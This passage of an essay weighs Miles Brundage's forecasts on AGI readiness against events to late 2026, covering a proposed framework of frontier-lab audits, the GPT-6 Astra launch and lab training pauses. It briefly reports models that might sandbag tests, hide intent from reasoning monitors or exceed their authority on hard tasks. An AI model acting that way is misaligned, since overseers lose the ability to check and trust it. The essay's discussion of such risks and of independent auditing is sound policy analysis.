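The claim about dozens of companies has the clearest deadline, but its condition is hard to test because people can disagree about whether a system could cause a catastrophe until one does. His claim about China has no date and doesn't specify how large a lead counts as "substantially" ahead. He also expected autocratic countries to build very sophisticated AI even if they were behind, so he would not have thought a strong Chinese model alone refuted his claim.

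The claim about free and paid AI is the easiest to check because anyone can compare what companies offer. For a short time, OpenAI gave free users its best model, GPT-4o, with tighter usage limits than paying users had. Brundage thought this period had ended because companies had learned to improve answers by using more computing power on each one, and would sell the better answers.

More boldly, he also thought it likely that within years, not decades, AI could produce enough economic growth to let people retire early at a high standard of living, if governments shared out the gains fairly. This claim will be much harder to prove wrong because it is about what AI could do and depends on what governments do.

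### How people read the post

OpenAI's spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to leave and was excited to follow his work. In the statement as NBC DFW quotes it, the spokesperson neither accepted nor disputed his judgment about readiness, so this does not confirm his belief that OpenAI's leadership agreed with him.

Of five accounts of his departure, only Lovely's kept both of Brundage's qualifiers, the remark about OpenAI's leaders and the distinction between being ready and being on track to be ready. CNBC quoted only his judgment about readiness. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, kept the first qualifier and dropped the second. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s AGI Czar Quits*, called Brundage "unequivocal" and wrote that he had shared his outlook with the leadership, whereas Brundage had said he thought they agreed with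 it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* was the least accurate account. It says Brundage expressed serious concern about the closure of his team, but he had only explained where its members were going. It also says he argued that technology companies have strong financial motives to resist effective regulation. He did not write that in the post, but current and former OpenAI employees had written something very similar in an open letter that June.

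These omissions changed the meaning. A judgment about October 2024 reads like a forecast of failure without the distinction between ready and on track, and Brundage sounds like a dissenter without the remark about the leadership. If he was right about OpenAI's leaders, they knew the company was not ready for what it was building, which is arguably more worrying than dissent.

Some readers looked for motives that Brundage had not given. Meyer noted that OpenAI had hired senior policy staff who took over parts of his work, and suggested that losing the economists might have finally prompted him to leave. In Obsolete, Lovely wondered whether OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company had played a part. Brundage had been concerned when it created a for-profit arm in 2019, though he came round to the idea. Lovely also quoted a commenter who reasoned that if Brundage had finished advising the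 executives, they must not have been listening.

Lovely suggested that Brundage might have held back for a reason. Harsh criticism puts pressure on a company, but it also deters cautious people from joining, which does harm if the company can still change. This explanation fits Brundage's advice to work at OpenAI, but so does the simpler one, which Lovely allowed, that he had few complaints. Brundage was willing to criticise OpenAI later, and in March 2025 he accused it of rewriting its safety history (Fortune, 2025).

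### Can "not ready" be wrong?

A critic could object that "not ready" is too loose to be wrong, and the definition in the post supports the objection. Brundage used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". He set no standard for any of these, so a lab with excellent security but no plan for spreading the benefits might still count as unready. "Increasingly capable" also has no upper limit, so a lab prepared for next year's systems could still be unready for the following year's, and he could repeat the verdict indefinitely.

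Brundage did not draw a finishing line because he thought the term "AGI" encouraged people to imagine a single threshold, which conflicts with the gradual view he had taken in 2019. His team had been working on levels of AI instead, and he hoped to publish a paper on them with OpenAI. According to Al-Sibai, the company's scale had five levels, ending with AI that can do the work of an organisation, and OpenAI believed it was close to the second. People could test a claim that a lab was not ready for level three only if someone had written down what that level requires of a lab, which Brundage did not do in the post.

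The objection holds for the bare verdict but not for the reasons he gave for concern. He wrote that companies struggled to prove their safety to others, that the office overseeing chip exports was severely short of staff and money, and that existing proposals for international competition were poor. Each of these claims could have been false in October 2024 and could stop being true. His judgment of OpenAI itself is much harder to check, because he described the company's gaps to its executives and board, not to the public.

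## How the expectations and the warning have fared since 2024

In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for independent audits of frontier labs. As Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Brundage had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces labs to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules". AVERI researches standards for audits and policies that would encourage labs to accept them, but does not carry out audits itself. It takes up the question of who would do the monitoring, which his 2017 club had left open.

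### Why outsiders cannot check the labs' claims

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose third-party audits, in which an independent body with access to non-public information examines a lab's safety and security claims. They found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. A few had more, under confidential contracts that let the lab influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

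Publishing more would help only up to a point. Criminals could use some details to get round a model's safeguards. Labs run some systems only internally, where the public cannot test them, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. The lab knows far more than the public does, but it also wants to release its product on time.

Even an honest test can mislead if people apply a result about one part of a company to the whole company. A lab may have good control of its public chatbot while running a research model with wider permissions internally. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous when a developer combines them in an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the public product's safeguards.

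Brundage and his co-authors therefore want auditors to examine a lab's models, its computing hardware and its governance, including who decides on a release and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would also check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows the law, industry practice and its own policies. The framework leaves out broader effects such as economic upheaval, so a lab could pass every audit without showing that it was ready to develop AGI "beneficially", which was part of Brundage's definition of readiness in 2024.

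### The four assurance levels

How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very rough estimates of cost:

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
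| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
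| AAL-4 | Continuous; surprise inspections, several independent teams, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a lab claims that its model cannot help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. At AAL-1, the auditors test the model for a few weeks and report whether they found evidence against the claim. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the lab's own tests, confirm that the public is using the model they tested, and read the records of the decision to release it. At AAL-3, they watch training and releases as they happen, and use computing records to check that the lab is not secretly training something else. At AAL-4, they assume the lab is trying to cheat and look for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Brundage and his co-authors think rival countries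 might need this level to trust an agreement on AI safety. He had this use in mind in 2024 when he compared the problem to arms control.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. Auditors can already carry out AAL-1 audits, such as the review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They estimated that AAL-2 would be possible in early to mid-2026. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. The sums are small for companies that train models on tens of thousands of chips, so cost is probably a smaller obstacle than the labs' reluctance to open their systems and records.

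### Doubts about the plan

Financial auditing shows how the plan could go wrong. Enron's auditors failed to stop the company's fraud, and Brundage and his co-authors warn against auditors who depend on a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and labs. Someone other than the lab must pay for audits from AAL-3 upwards, but the lab can still pay its own auditor at the lower levels, which are the only ones practical in the near term.

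By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. One of its funders, the AI Underwriting Company, insures against AI risks and would benefit if insurers required audits. Two of the company's employees co-wrote the paper. AVERI has also taken donations from current and former lab employees, though not from executives. It avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it doesn't sell audits, but its funders still have an interest in the outcome.

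Voluntary audits have the same weakness as the 2017 club, because careful labs would take on the burden while careless ones stayed away. Brundage now hopes that insurers, investors, governments and large customers will demand audits. This is an improvement on the club, since even the leading lab needs customers. But the framework covers only models whose weights the developer keeps private, so it would mostly miss the best Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download.

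Audits could also make a race worse. In the 2013 race model, teams took more risks when they knew who was ahead, and an auditor who works for several labs may learn which one is ahead. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that information could pass between companies through a shared auditor. They suggest secure rooms and strict confidentiality agreements, but these are better at protecting a lab's designs than at hiding its lead.

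### Did OpenAI announce AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He said "I think it might be about this model" and left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He was also quoted as saying "I think we're there" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

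Journalists disagreed about whether he was speaking for the company. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI considered Astra the likely start of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI. Horne's account better fits OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, which mentions AGI only in a line about making sure that it benefits all of humanity.

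The test results are mixed. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar puzzles, and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt says Astra solved 96% of the levels more efficiently than the human baseline. But Astra scored only 59% and 41% on two tests of computer work across professions. The lower scores matter more because OpenAI defines AGI by performance at work, though without human scores for comparison they cannot show whether Astra meets that definition.

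If Brockman was right, labs had no time left to become ready before AGI arrived, and Brundage's distinction between being ready and being on track to be ready would no longer matter.

### "No one is prepared"

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He thought no lab had solved alignment (making an AI try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. This supports Brundage's guess that OpenAI's leaders agreed with him, though Pachocki was describing the situation in 2026, when models were much stronger.

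Pachocki worried most that researchers were losing their best way to check a reasoning model, which is to read the thoughts it writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries to reward only the results, not the written reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write, and can solve more problems without writing anything down.

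Pachocki called racing ahead at all costs absurd. In the same essay he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. This is the incentive Brundage had described in 2017, and it remained even though Pachocki was aware of the danger. Pachocki wanted governments to make safety standards mandatory and suggested third-party auditors as one way to enforce them.

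People at Anthropic were also worried. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Brundage was not this pessimistic about any lab in his post.

Some researchers had become more hopeful. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso explains that he quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Astra's results in an OpenAI test gave some support to this optimism. The test checks whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is hard or impossible.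 The previous model did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, which makes good behaviour harder to confirm.

### A lab that stopped

In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks in August and putting its largest planned run of that kind on hold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It then stopped all training of its most advanced models from 20 September to 1 October.

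During that pause OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The first Astra's excellent results had not guaranteed that its successor would behave as well.

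OpenAI resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also now writes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and reviews each model before staff use it and again before release.

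OpenAI's pause is the best evidence against a purely cynical view of the labs. The company faced a choice that labs had not yet faced in 2017, and it chose caution, at least for eleven days. But it decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again. To rule out a secret training run during the pause, outsiders would have needed an AAL-3 audit, one level above the AAL-2 that Brundage wants leading labs to reach next.

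### Governments

Governments have gained some of the expertise Brundage wanted them to have. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (successor to the institute he had asked Congress to fund) test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit these bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

Governments have little power to require a review before a model is released. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the US review of new models as voluntary and says the government has not published its details. Constantin adds that the review is not official clearance, and that the European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once the model is on the market. A dangerous model could therefore do harm before the US government or the Commission could stop it.

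California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put legal duties on frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues compared the laws with their own four risk categories and found that both fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more, and asks labs whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. None of these measures creates a general requirement for audits. By January 2026 President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws, and his administration had not proposed a national standard to replace them.

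The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review (July 2026). The delay is a setback for regulation in general, but it has little to do with AGI readiness, because the rules depend on how a company uses AI rather than how powerful the model is.

By September 2026 policymakers had the sense of urgency that Brundage had hoped for, but they did not always respond as he wanted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that the US could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Brundage had feared this response in both 2017 and 2024. The government was divided, however, and some members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

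### The six expectations from 2017

AI policy has moved from principles to specific proposals, but more slowly than Brundage hoped. In 2024 he was still complaining that many proposals were vague. The assurance levels, which are specific enough for a lab to follow, came almost nine years after the interview.

(b) He was right that jobs would multiply. AI strategy had only one large group in 2016, whereas the auditing paper has contributors from more than two dozen organisations. His guess that competition for jobs would ease slightly is harder to judge. In auditing, at least, there is a shortage of qualified people, and Kahn notes that labs often hire them away with lucrative offers.

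(c) No lone inventor has overtaken the top organisations, and that now looks even less likely to happen, since OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra. But the top organisations have changed. On a general index of AI ability that OpenAI published with Astra, the best model from Anthropic, which did not exist in 2017, scored 65.7 and Astra scored 61.2. Brundage's forecast has held because it was narrow, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that the leaders of 2017 were safe from newcomers.

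(d) The leading developers have coordinated a little. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the closest event so far to the "mutual vetting" Brundage had imagined, though he had spoken of safety procedures rather than models. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), but OpenAI then paused alone.

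Support for coordination has grown faster than actual coordination. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing laws that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. Like Brundage in 2024, he called for regulation instead of a voluntary agreement.

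(e) Attackers with few resources can now do more. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, CyberScoop reported that month. Many attackers relied on cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This is close to what Brundage meant by a rising "floor", although the increase was more sudden than the steady one he expected.

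(f) Legislatures have done more than discuss long-term questions. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that cover frontier AI. This expectation was the easiest of the six to get right.

### The claims from 2024

Brundage expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of causing a catastrophe within a few years at most. Two years later, the evidence suggests that a handful do. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Dozens of companies could still have such systems soon, because they can download open-weight models instead of training their own.

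He claimed that Western countries would stay substantially ahead of China. They are still ahead, but it is doubtful that their lead is substantial. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Brundage and his co-authors count a model as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best, so by their definition China has frontier AI, a possibility he had allowed for in 2024.

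The gap between free and paid AI has grown, at least at OpenAI. Free users could use GPT-4o in 2024, but Astra went first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. Customers on the more expensive plans also got a stronger version called Astra Pro. Demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan, which fits Brundage's explanation that computing power would become the scarce resource. OpenAI also reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, and ordinary customers cannot buy access to them.
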